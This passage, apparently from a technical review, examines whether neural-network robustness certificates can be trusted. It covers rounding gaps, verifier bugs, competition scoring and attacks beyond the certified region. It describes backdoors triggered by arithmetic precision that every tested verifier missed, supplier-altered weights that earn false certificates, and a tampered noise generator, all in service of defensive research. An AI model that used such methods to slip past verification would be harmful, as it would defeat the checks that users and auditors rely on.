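A programmer can keep rounding errors from invalidating a verifier's bounds by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the resulting range always contains the exact answer. Szász and colleagues call such a verifier theoretically sound. They distinguish this from practical soundness, which requires the range to contain every output the network might produce when it runs.

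The sum from the beginning of this section shows how a range can be correct for exact arithmetic but exclude the network's actual output. Suppose a verifier calculates (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 and gets the range [1, 1], which contains the exact answer, 1. If the network adds the same terms in single precision as (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴, it outputs 0. Giving the verifier more precision does not help, because in double precision it gets [1, 1] in either order, while a single-precision network can still output 0.

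Szász and colleagues built backdoors that exploit this gap, triggered by either the precision of the arithmetic or the order of operations. One network had an accuracy of 98.11% normally and 0.11% in an environment that triggered the hidden behavior. Every verifier they tested missed it because the verifiers analyzed the exact function, or a close approximation to it, where the behavior does not occur. The machine triggers the behavior, so no unusual input is necessary. A developer who tests such a network only on a machine that doesn't trigger the behavior would miss it too.

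A verifier could in principle allow for every environment, but Szász and colleagues argue that this makes the problem much harder to compute. Zombori and colleagues had already pointed out that when a machine adds numbers in parallel, the number of possible orders grows exponentially with the length of the sum.

"The network" can be ambiguous. According to *TorchLean* (2026), a project that describes neural networks in the proof language Lean, a trained model may exist as ordinary code, an exported file and a compiler's internal version. Unless developers state exactly which version a proof covers, they may prove a property of one and run another.

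### Borderline inputs and supplied networks

Many of these counterexamples sit at the edge of the certified region, so it is unclear how much they matter. Jia and Rinard dimmed their images until the images were barely robust, and Jin and colleagues ran the neural network verifiers at distances where they already had an adversarial example. An attacker who can cause an error at a distance of 0.0999999 in a network certified as safe up to 0.1 has gained almost nothing in practice.

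Murray provides the most direct evidence, from an attack on a certifier built by Tobler and colleagues. The certifier has a machine-checked proof of correctness and calculates in exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. Its Lipschitz bounds are loose, which leaves some margin for rounding errors in the network. Murray still collected 30 false certificates for each of three networks running in single precision, but all were for ℓ2 radii of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ or less. A second search, using ordinary test images and the standard radii for these networks (0.141 to 0.3), found none.

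Results for randomized smoothing also suggest that ordinary models are fairly safe. Voráček and Hein compared the standard procedure with a corrected one on ordinary image classifiers and found nearly identical certified accuracies. On current evidence, rounding leaves a gap in the proof for an honestly trained network in single precision, but it is not yet a practical route of attack. Murray adds that this safety depends on the rounding errors being tiny, which the certifier never checks.

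Lower precision weakens this reassurance. In half precision, Murray found false certificates for the same three networks at radii of up to 9 × 10⁻³, which is thousands of times larger than in single precision but still well below the standard radii.

Rounding errors are a more serious problem if the attacker supplies the network. Murray altered the weights of the three networks so that their rounding errors grew about a million times larger, while the exact functions stayed nearly the same. Accuracy on MNIST fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. The search then refuted 24 of those certificates, along with 204 on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 370 on CIFAR-10, which was 7.9% of the certificates there. The true numbers may be higher because the search can miss counterexamples. The certificates failed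 on ordinary test images at standard radii, where users would rely on them.

People rely on networks they did not train. Jia and Rinard imagine a company that uses a verifier to decide whether to accept an untrusted network. Voráček and Hein consider a certification agency that measures robustness on test images the manufacturer has seen. The manufacturer could combine a normal classifier with one that earns false certificates on exactly those images. They compare this to the diesel scandal, in which cars detected laboratory tests and reduced their emissions only then. Neither scenario has a documented real case, but in each the supplier has a motive to cheat and complete control over the weights.

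An ordinary backdoor can escape a certificate only if its trigger lies outside the certified region. A supplier who exploits rounding errors can put the trigger inside that region, where the certificate is supposed to guarantee that the network's prediction won't change. A certificate that ignores rounding is therefore weak evidence about a network whose supplier has a reason to cheat, however large the certified radius.

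### Repairs to the verifier's arithmetic

The most thorough fix is to calculate in exact fractions, but this is slow. Murray reports that the exact calculation behind the Lipschitz bound takes tens of hours for the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network. Exact solvers for verification are also slow, and Jia and Rinard identify two other problems with them. Every step that prepares the constraints must be exact, and the result applies only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic. They knew of no deep-learning library that provided it.

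Interval arithmetic, which tracks a range for each number and always rounds outward, needs much less computation. The certifier reports the lower end of the radius's range. Jin and colleagues prove that this value never exceeds the exact radius if the original method was sound in exact arithmetic. When they tested it on the random linear classifiers, none of their attacks worked in either threat model. By itself, this repair makes a verifier only theoretically sound, because it does not limit what the network computes when it runs.

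For randomized smoothing of images, Voráček and Hein offer a repair that adds almost no computing time if the same noise is reused for every image. Their program draws the noisy pixel values directly from a list of whole numbers, instead of adding Gaussian noise to an image and letting the computer round the result. It calculates the probability of each value beforehand to very high accuracy, and its only assumption about randomness is access to a fair coin. With reused noise, certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82, and an ImageNet image 8.67 seconds instead of 8.65. With fresh noise each time, the figures rise to 31.70 and 129 seconds. Reuse keeps each certificate valid, but errors on different images are no longer independent.

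In the single-value example that originally received a radius of 1.26, the corrected procedure certifies a radius of only 0.6, which is less than the distance at which the answer changes. Smoothing also has an advantage over other methods because the network's internal rounding becomes part of the classifier being certified. But this applies only to the classifier as it ran during certification, and a different machine may run a slightly different one.

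### Including the network's rounding in the proof

The other methods need an explicit limit on how far the running network can stray from the exact function. Murray derives one for certifiers based on Lipschitz bounds. A larger Lipschitz constant would not be enough, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The method therefore keeps the exact function's constant and limits the rounding error separately, one layer at a time:

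> Dₙ = αₙ × Dₙ₋₁ + βₙ

Here Dₙ is an upper bound on the total error after layer n, αₙ is the most that the layer can amplify an error it receives, and βₙ is the new error from the layer's own sums. The input has no error, so D₀ is zero. The method must also show that no number in the network grows too large for the format, since the error formulas do not hold if one does.

The certifier then accepts an input x at radius r only if, for every rival class:

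> computed lead at x − L × r − E(x) − E(region) > 0

Each of the three subtractions covers one step of the proof. E(x) covers the difference between the computed lead and the exact lead at x. L × r is the most the exact lead can fall between x and any other input in the region. E(region) covers the difference between the exact and computed leads at that other input, wherever it is in the region. The error limits E(x) and E(region) hold for any order of addition, so there is no need to check each order separately.

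The certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches and certified nothing on the networks with altered weights. The table compares Murray's method with ERAN, an established verifier that can also allow for rounding, by the share of test images that the network classified correctly and the tool certified. For the third column, the certifier also ran each network in double precision and measured some of the rounding error instead of assuming the worst case.

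| Test set | New method, exact arithmetic assumed | New method, rounding included | New method, with measurements | ERAN, exact arithmetic assumed | ERAN, rounding included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
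| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

On four of the five test sets, the new method loses very little by accounting for rounding. CIFAR-10 is the exception, mainly because its inputs are large compared with the radius, which makes the rounding errors large compared with the change under study. The comparison with ERAN is not entirely even. ERAN benefited from having to certify a smaller region, and from Murray accounting for less rounding error than a sound proof would require. But the new method benefited from networks that had been trained to suit Lipschitz bounds.

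The method does not yet work for the number formats with the largest rounding errors. As a rule of thumb, the error in a sum of 3,072 products can reach about 0.02% of the combined size of its terms in single precision. In half precision the same rule gives 150%, and neither the new certifier nor ERAN certified anything. The theory also does not cover functions that round internally, such as the sigmoid, or some of the merged operations that accelerators use. Extending it to the chips that run large models is future work.

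Another approach is to translate the network into an ordinary program and give it to a general software verifier that reasons about the floating-point operations themselves. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested several such verifiers on 912 problems. In its basic configuration, ESBMC answered 162 correctly and none incorrectly, but ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC answered 371 correctly and 121 incorrectly, rejecting properties that were true. This approach matches the running program most closely, but for now it works only on small networks.

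### Fixed-point networks

Developers can also change the network to make it easier to verify. In fixed-point arithmetic, every number is a whole multiple of some small unit, so the network effectively calculates with integers. Adding integers gives the same result in any order, as long as no number grows too large for the format. Jia and Rinard suggest making the unit coarse enough that rounding to the nearest multiple removes any difference between implementations. Sound and complete verifiers already exist for the most extreme version, binarized networks, which restrict numbers to two values.

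A developer who uses fixed-point arithmetic must verify the fixed-point network itself, because converting an already certified network changes its function slightly and the old certificates do not carry over. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (Kushner, McCleeary and Brain, 2026) reports early tests, mostly on Fashion MNIST, in which conversion to lower precision seldom changed a result, but the changes that did occur were serious and hard to predict.

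Fixed-point networks may also be easier to verify in theory. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) points out that fixed-point addition works digit by digit, with a carry from the previous digit, while floating-point addition must first align two numbers of different scales. The paper proves an upper limit on the memory needed to verify floating-point networks only when the size of the exponent is fixed, and leaves the general case open.

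Kushner and colleagues consider all existing repairs too inefficient for the small devices that often run safety-critical networks. They propose calculating the most significant digits of each number first and continuing only when the next step needs more. A ReLU, for instance, often needs only the sign of its input to decide whether to output zero. In one example network, the first block of digits was enough to settle 92.3% of nearly nine million comparisons. A software version exists but is slow, and the researchers are still designing the hardware that would make the method practical.

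### Stating the deployment environment

None of these repairs covers every machine, so a certificate needs to specify which machines it applies to. Jia and Rinard asked makers of sound verifiers to do this, because a proof that allows for rounding in an ordinary sum may fail for the Winograd method or a lower-precision chip. Murray's detailed conditions require, for example, that the computer round each operation separately to the nearest available number and keep extremely small numbers instead of replacing them with zero.

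TensorFlow, a popular machine-learning library, does not meet the second condition because it replaces such numbers with zero in single precision. Murray therefore ran the networks with a simpler program and checked that this program met the conditions. An extension of the theory allows for TensorFlow's behavior, but it has no machine-checked proof. If the conditions had not been stated, a user could easily have run a certified network in an environment that the proof did not cover.

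Keeping a system within the stated conditions takes continuing work, because a library update or a new graphics card can change the order of operations. Developers can enforce a fixed order with special software, though *TAO* notes that this slows the system and takes engineering effort. It also mentions FPRev, a tool that works out the order in which a system adds numbers. An operator could use such a tool after each update to check that the order still matches the certificate. This check would not catch hardware faults, which Kushner and colleagues raise as a separate danger for small devices. Radiation or a deliberate attack can flip a stored bit, and the network then runs with a number that proofs about its original weights do not cover.

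## Are the programs that issue certificates correct?

Even on perfect hardware, a certificate can be false because the verifier's code contains a mistake. Papers on verification usually prove that an algorithm is sound, but that proof doesn't cover the program that implements the algorithm and issues the certificates.

A small slip is enough. To calculate a lower limit, interval bound propagation pairs each negative weight with the upper end of the input's range. Suppose a programmer uses the lower end by mistake. For the earlier classifier that scores x₁ − x₂, at the input (1.0, 0.5) with changes of up to r, the two versions give:

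> correct lower limit = (1.0 − r) − (0.5 + r) = 0.5 − 2r
> faulty lower limit = (1.0 − r) − (0.5 − r) = 0.5

The correct limit reaches zero at r = 0.25, where the answer can flip. The faulty limit stays at 0.5, so the program would certify any radius. It would also run normally and print plausible numbers.

### A perfect score in 2023

*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) summarizes a contest in which seven teams ran their verifiers on 14 benchmarks. One benchmark used vision transformers, which apply the architecture behind language models to images. One verifier, Marabou, reported proving all of this benchmark's properties. According to *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), that result was later found to be unsound because of problems with how Marabou used an external solver.

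The other tools could not expose the error because none found a counterexample to any property in the benchmark. Its designers had removed the images on which a strong attack succeeded, along with those that were easy to verify. Each remaining property was either true but hard to prove, or false with a counterexample that nobody had found.

A verifier that reports a property as false can supply a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it, but a verifier that reports a property as true normally supplies nothing to check. The competition's organizers therefore compare the tools' results and count a claimed proof as incorrect if another tool produces a valid counterexample. If no tool does, the claim earns full points even if it is wrong.

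The same benchmark produced a similar result in 2026. A tool called ACT reported proving all 200 properties and received full points, while α,β-CROWN, in second place, proved 123. These results may be correct, but ACT proved only 35 properties on a benchmark of CIFAR-100 image classifiers, where α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT also had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. The vision-transformer result needs independent confirmation, especially since Ladner and colleagues include a warning from the benchmark's designers that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

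### Counterexamples planted in advance

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to test verifiers on problems with known answers. They trained small networks to misclassify chosen points by a slim margin while resisting attacks everywhere else. They then attacked the networks much harder than they had in training, and kept only the planted counterexamples that these attacks failed to find. The benchmark has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples. If a verifier reports that it has proved a property with a hidden counterexample, the result is wrong, and no second tool is needed to show it.

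The networks take 10 to 75 input values and classify random data. Zhou and colleagues kept them small because a test can't show whether a verifier has bugs if the verifier runs out of time on a large network. They also included inputs without planted counterexamples, so that developers could not assume every property was false.

The test exposed false proofs by three well-established verifiers. The counts below follow from the percentages that Zhou and colleagues report.

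| Verifier | Type of network | False proofs | Hidden counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, 2023 version | Vision transformer | 19 | 20 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | Convolutional, with tanh | 10 | 18 |
| α,β-CROWN | Convolutional, with average pooling | 7 or 10 | 20 |
| NeuralSAT | Convolutional, with average pooling | 4 or 10 | 20 |

The ranges for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT depend on whether the tool split the problem by input values or by neurons. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced no false claims, but neither could process the vision transformers.

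The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a single fault in auto_LiRPA, the library both verifiers used to calculate their bounds. The fault affected average-pooling layers, which slide a small window across an image and replace the values in each window with their average. The kernel size is the width of the window, and the stride is how far it moves each time. With a kernel size of 3, the windows sit side by side if the stride is 3, but they overlap if it is 1, so one pixel can affect several averages. The library calculated bounds as if the kernel size and stride were always equal. When they differed, it gave unsound bounds without any warning. Its developers fixed the fault after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases.

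On one of these networks, both verifiers falsely proved all nine properties that had hidden counterexamples, so comparing their results would have seemed to confirm the proofs. Agreement is good evidence only if the tools could have failed independently, and many tools still share parts. In the 2026 competition, a third tool, SuperSimple, also used auto_LiRPA, and six of the thirteen tools could call the same commercial solver, Gurobi. Marabou's developers suspect that its false proofs came from how it interacted with Gurobi, but nobody has found the exact cause.

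A clean result on SoundnessBench is weaker evidence than a failure. With 100 seconds per property, the tools often reached no conclusion. On the networks with one convolutional layer, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT proved between 25% and 47.5% of the ordinary properties, and a verifier that reports few proofs has few chances to report a false one. The benchmark also tests only nine network designs, so it could easily miss a fault in how a verifier handles a type of layer that none of them contains.

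### The competition's record

The annual competition gives a tool 10 points for each correct answer, takes away 150 for each incorrect one, and gives nothing for "unknown". If q is the chance that the organizers will count a claim as incorrect, making the claim gains points on average when:

> 10 × (1 − q) − 150 × q > 0, which means q < 1/16

A tool can therefore gain by guessing when it is about 94% sure. The true threshold is lower, because a false proof is penalized only if another tool finds a counterexample. A tool's score on a benchmark also cannot fall below zero.

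The organizers must also decide whether a counterexample counts if it falls just short of violating a property. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found that rounding could make the same counterexample violate a property on one machine but not on another. They published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that accepted counterexamples within a millionth of violating the property. The 2026 competition changed the rule again.

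| Competition | Counterexamples that count against a claimed proof | Incorrect results, main track |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, strict rule | Exact violations only | 62 |
| 2025, tolerant rule | Violations to within 0.000001 | 495 |
| 2026 | Exact violations only | 1,135 |

Most of the difference between the two 2025 totals comes from SobolBox, a tool that estimates a network's range of outputs by sampling. Its errors rose from 55 to 437. In 2026, its developer described its proofs as "high-confidence but unsound". On one 2025 benchmark of 1,080 properties, α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for all but 433, but under the strict rule SobolBox still received credit for 795 proofs and earned 64% of the winner's score.

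The choice of rule also changed the results of tools that do aim for soundness. The 2025 competition included a version of SoundnessBench with 50 properties. α,β-CROWN reported a counterexample for every one, but NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of them and CORA for 18. Under the strict rule, all three tools earned points for these contradictory answers. With a tolerance of a millionth, all 30 proofs counted as incorrect, and NeuralSAT fell from 420 points to −1,500. On CIFAR-100, a verifier called NNV came first under the strict rule with 190 proofs and last under the tolerant one, where 19 of them counted as incorrect. One of NNV's methods offers only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain some of those 19.

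For 2026, the organizers required a counterexample to lie exactly inside the permitted region and ran the network on it in a fixed software environment. A counterexample whose output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001 now earns full points for the tool that found it but does not count against another tool's proof. In borderline cases, two tools can still both earn points for contradictory answers. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and accept that a counterexample very close to the boundary may be valid in one environment and invalid in another.

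Agate, the tool with the late bug in its counterexample code, produced 955 of the 1,135 incorrect results in 2026, so that year's total looks much worse than it is. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and five other tools shared the remaining 28. The competition's totals do not separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples, and they leave out false proofs that no other tool refuted. Because the tools, benchmarks and rules change from year to year, the totals do not show whether verifiers are becoming more reliable.

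The leading tools made few known errors. α,β-CROWN gave 3,164 correct answers and one incorrect one in the 2026 main track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 correct answers and no incorrect ones, although its developers had "vibe-coded" it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. These results are good evidence against frequent, obvious bugs on the kinds of network tested, but weaker evidence against rare faults or bugs in handling unusual layers. The 2026 version of SoundnessBench, for example, uses only standard layers, not the pooling, tanh and transformer layers in which Zhou and colleagues found all the false proofs. The organizers are still considering whether to score such benchmarks against their known answers instead of other tools' counterexamples.

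### Random numbers

A verifier based on randomized smoothing also relies on the random-number generator that supplies its noise. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson showed that an attacker who tampers with this generator can falsify the certificates, even if the network, the theorem and the rest of the program are correct.

The size of the error depends on how far the tampering shifts the vote. With a noise level σ of 0.5, suppose the winning class would get 90% of the votes under true Gaussian noise, which supports a radius of 0.64. If the supplied noise makes the program estimate that share at 99%, it reports a radius of 1.16. Taking more samples from the same generator only narrows the estimate around the wrong percentage. The allowance for a 0.1% chance of error doesn't cover this case, since it holds only if the samples are genuinely random.

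Voráček and Hein's repair for rounding does not remove this risk, because it still needs unbiased random bits. An auditor could repeat the certification with an independent source of randomness, but that would take as much computation as the original.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could also output a proof whenever it reports that a property is true, and a separate program could check that proof. Zhou and colleagues cite 2022 work by Omri Isac and others on verifiers that do this. Checking a proof can take only simple arithmetic, even if finding it takes a long search with complicated code.

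The two-input classifier shows how this works. When each number can change by up to 0.1, x₁ is at least 0.9 and x₂ is at most 0.6. An adversarial example would need a score of zero or less. The proof tells the checker to combine the constraints:

> x₁ ≥ 0.9
> −x₂ ≥ −0.6
> sum: x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.3

The sum contradicts a score of zero or less, so no adversarial example exists. In general, the proof gives a multiplier for each constraint, and the checker adds up the multiplied constraints. For a ReLU network, the proof needs a list of multipliers for every combination of cases that the search examined, and the checker must also confirm that the cases cover every possibility. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the cases or found the multipliers. If a solver wrongly reports that no counterexample exists, as may have happened with Marabou, there is no valid proof of that claim, so a correct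 checker will reject whatever the verifier supplies.

A checker of this kind can be short enough for people to inspect closely or prove correct with a computer. Users then no longer have to trust the search code, the GPU routines or the commercial solver, but they still have to trust the checker and the translation of the network into constraints. The pooling fault could go undetected if the checker received its constraints from the faulty library. To catch it, the checker would have to build the constraints itself from the original network file.

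Users also have to trust that the file states the property they care about. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's original format for properties had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own code to read it, and the tools accepted slightly different versions. A new format with a formal grammar and ready-made code for reading it came into use in 2026. Sometimes the verified network is a substitute for the original. One benchmark is based on a database system that used several networks in a tree. Verifiers could not easily handle the tree, so the benchmark's designers trained a single larger network instead, and even a correct proof about that network would not cover the tree.

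Checking a proof also doesn't show that the network behaves as the proof describes when it runs. Murray found false certificates even though the certifier itself had a machine-checked proof.

Proofs also have practical drawbacks. They can become very large when the search examines many cases, and developers have to modify each verifier to produce them. A verifier that calculates in floating point may supply slightly inaccurate numbers, so that an exact checker rejects the proof of a true property. This would leave the user without a certificate but would not create a false one. Zhou and colleagues add that existing proof production works only with a specific verifier and cannot test the others, so they see a separate need for benchmarks like theirs. NeuralSAT's developers have since published their own work on generating and checking proofs. The competition's organizers named mandatory proofs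 as a long-term goal in both 2025 and 2026, but do not require them yet.

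## What happens when an attacker leaves the certified region?

Even if a verifier has no bugs and its proof allows for rounding, a certificate covers only changes up to the certified radius. For full-size photographs, that radius is tiny. If an attacker brightens all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 color image by the same amount c, on a scale from 0 to 1, the image moves an ℓ2 distance of:

> √150,528 × c ≈ 388 × c

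A uniform brightening of about 0.0013 therefore reaches the edge of the 0.5 radius from Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet result. This is a third of one gray level out of 255, too small for an ordinary image file to store. The table gives distances for other changes that would not confuse a person.

| Change to a 224 by 224 image | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|
| Brighten every pixel by one gray level | 1.5 |
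| Turn a single white pixel black | 1.7 |
| Brighten every pixel by ten gray levels | 15.2 |
| Put a black sticker of 10 by 10 pixels on a white wall | 17.3 |
| Shift a picture that is half black and half white sideways by one pixel | 25.9 |

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) also uses a one-pixel shift as an example. People barely notice the shift, but for most images it is a large change by all the usual measures of distance.

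### What real attackers do

Gilmer and colleagues compared the usual threat model with attacks on real products. They found that well over fifty papers on defenses used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They looked for a product or service whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could notice, and found no compelling example.

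The attackers that Gilmer and colleagues did find worked under different constraints. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but viewers will put up with cropping, a large border or a recording filmed from a television screen. Spammers often compose their images from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. Someone barred from a building can try to get past its face-recognition system in any disguise that doesn't make the guards suspicious. Gilmer and colleagues also point out that an attacker could knock over a stop sign instead of subtly altering it to fool a self-driving car, an example that papers on defenses often use.

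Later work mostly agrees. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) cites abundant evidence that actual attackers use simple tactics. In slides about the paper, Apruzzese reports that a search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, found no incidents caused by adversarial examples. The slides also describe a commercial phishing detector that gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples in July 2022 alone. These samples lay close to the detector's decision boundary, where even a perfect verifier could certify only a very small radius.

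*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) takes the same view of systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders normally can't see such a system's gradients or send it test queries, and the most practical attacks are blind changes that require neither. This conclusion is convenient for the paper's argument that operators can do without expensive defenses.

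This evidence is limited because victims may never notice or report a subtle attack that succeeds. Protection against small changes is also necessary in one sense, since an attacker who can make any change can make a small one. But it may not be worth the extra errors on ordinary inputs, because few people use such attacks. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that this trade would improve a stop-sign classifier.

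### Valid certificates for wrong answers

Outside the certified region, an attacker can make a classifier both give a wrong answer and certify it. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered images so that a certified classifier issued spoofed certificates, which are valid certificates for wrong labels.

An ordinary adversarial example usually lies just across the decision boundary, so its certified radius is close to zero. Ghiasi and colleagues' Shadow Attack moves the image much further, to a point where the classifier gives nearly all the surrounding images the same wrong label. The total change is large, but it is smooth and mostly affects brightness, so the image still looks natural. In one case, a classifier labeled a black swan as a hook and certified that label with a large radius.

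Against randomized smoothing, the less restricted version of the attack succeeded on every test image for which the classifier gave an answer, and a version limited to shades of gray succeeded on 98.5%. The table compares the mean ℓ2 radii.

| Images | Noise level σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
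| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that attacked images received larger certified radii on average, but two of the three ImageNet rows contradict this. One likely reason is that, to save computing time, they tried only 10 of the 999 wrong classes for each ImageNet image. On CIFAR-10 they tried every wrong class and kept the best result.

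Rejecting images with small radii to catch attacks would backfire on CIFAR-10, where the attacked images have the larger radii, and would help only a little on ImageNet. If the radii at a noise level of 0.50 follow bell curves with the means and spreads that Ghiasi and colleagues report, a cutoff of 0.5 would reject about 31% of the natural images and accept about 26% of the attacked ones.

Networks trained with bound propagation have the same problem as smoothed ones. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks that Zhang and others had trained this way. For the larger networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, about 33% of attacked images were certified with a wrong label, while about 29% of natural images were certified with the correct one. At 2/255 the paper's table implies 50% and 46%, although the attack success rate given in its text is only about 15%.

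### Smaller changes and ghost certificates

The Shadow Attack makes large changes, and Ghiasi and colleagues did not test whether people notice them. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025) asked whether much smaller changes would also work. They altered only the parts of a picture that matter most to the classifier, with changes that followed the natural outlines of objects. They call the results ghost certificates.

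In one example, the original ImageNet picture had a certified radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack moved it an ℓ2 distance of 13.28 and obtained a radius of 1.14 for a wrong label. The new attack moved it a distance of only 4 and obtained a radius of 1.23. That is the largest radius the procedure can produce with 1,000 noisy copies and a noise level of 0.5, so the classifier apparently gave every copy the wrong label.

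Vo and colleagues tested three defenses, each with about 100 images that it had originally classified correctly:

- **One smoothed network.** The new attack succeeded more often than the Shadow Attack at every noise level, and its spoofed radii often matched or exceeded the radii of the original images.
- **A smoothed group of three networks.** At a noise level of 0.25, the new attack succeeded almost every time, against about 40% for the Shadow Attack. When the attacker had to obtain a particular wrong label, the rates were over 80% and just over 20%.
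- **DensePure, which removes the noise with an image-generating model before classifying.** Success ranged from 30% to 100% depending on how much change the attacker could make. Vo and colleagues still consider this the most effective of the three defenses.

The success rates for attacks that accept any wrong label may be too high. According to an appendix, an attack counted as successful if the image no longer received a certificate for its original label, which would include cases where the classifier gave no answer. The rates for attacks that target a particular wrong label don't have this problem, because those attacks succeeded only if the image received a certificate for that label.

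The attack also succeeded less often when the changes were small. In a test with 20 images against the group of three networks at a noise level of 0.5, it succeeded 35% of the time with an ℓ2 limit of 2 and 90% of the time with a limit of 10. When it had to produce a particular wrong label, its success rates were 0% and 30%.

Vo and colleagues showed people one image from their new attack and one from an older attack, and asked which looked more natural. Between 58% and 74% chose the new attack's image, depending on the size of the change. This shows that the new attack is less noticeable than the old one, but not that its changes are imperceptible, as Vo and colleagues call them, because nobody compared the altered images with the originals.

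Certificates do limit how small a spoofing change can be. If the original image x has a certified radius r, and the altered image x′ has a certified radius r′ for a different label, then the two regions cannot overlap. An image in both would need two labels at once. So:

> distance(x, x′) > r + r′

This limit is too low to make an attack visible. Even if both radii are 1.23, the attacker needs a distance of only about 2.5, which brightening every pixel by 1.6 gray levels would reach. The attacks above made larger changes than the limit requires, so future attacks might succeed with smaller changes.

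### Regions that are too large

A larger certified radius would force attackers to make larger changes. But if the region is too large, the correct answer may change inside it, and the certificate then guarantees that the classifier will miss the change. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls inputs where this happens invariance-based adversarial examples.

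Researchers attacked an MNIST digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so this radius lets an attacker turn any black pixel dark gray and any white pixel light gray, which is enough to redraw parts of a digit. The researchers used an automated method to alter 100 test images within this limit, and one researcher altered another 50 by hand. Forty people then labeled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits.

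| Altered images at radius 0.4 | People chose a new label | Classifier agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 made automatically | 37% | 63% |
| 50 made by hand | 88% | 12% |

The classifier behaved as the proof guaranteed. It gave 96% of the automatically altered images their original test label, but for many of them that label was no longer right. With ten digits, 12% agreement is about what guessing would achieve. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is mathematically correct, but they object to calling the result 87% robust accuracy because that figure depends on the original label being correct throughout the region.

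Training for robustness made this problem worse. Tramèr and colleagues tested several uncertified classifiers on the images that people had relabeled at a radius of 0.3. An ordinary network agreed with the new human labels 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained for that radius never did.

No radius solves the problem if the distance measure doesn't match human judgment. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure that matches perfectly is as hard as the original classification task. With such a measure, each image would be closer to every image with the same label than to any image with a different label, so anyone could classify a new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labeled neighbor.

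In one ImageNet example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes an ℓ2 change of 19. Brightening the original picture by 13 gray levels takes a change of about 20, if it has the usual 224 by 224 pixels. An ℓ2 region large enough to cover that brightening would therefore also contain the pineapple picture, and a certificate for the region would guarantee that the classifier labels the pineapple picture a goldfinch.

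For now, this is mainly a problem for MNIST, the only dataset on which Tramèr and colleagues considered strong robustness achievable. Certified radii on ImageNet are far below 19, but the result still limits what researchers can gain by enlarging ℓ2 and ℓ∞ regions.

### Can certificates help attackers?

A certificate gives an attacker a distance within which searching is pointless. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, used this distance to start their search outside the certified region. Once they had a misclassified image, they used its own certificate to calculate how far they could move it back toward the original while keeping the wrong label.

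One paper reports that an attack guided by certificates found minimal adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks, and reduced the median size of the change to the input by more than 10%. The certificates also made the attack faster. On ImageNet at a noise level of 0.5, it took 4.5 seconds per image, compared with 51 seconds for projected gradient descent, a standard attack.

The ImageNet comparison may overstate the new attack's advantage, however. The new attack's median change was 1.14, against 2.05 for the standard attack, but it succeeded on only 63% of the images, against 82%. The medians cover only successful attacks, so part of the difference may come from the new attack failing on harder images. On CIFAR-10, the success rates were nearly equal (91% and 92%), and the new attack's median was 0.83, against 0.92 for the standard attack.

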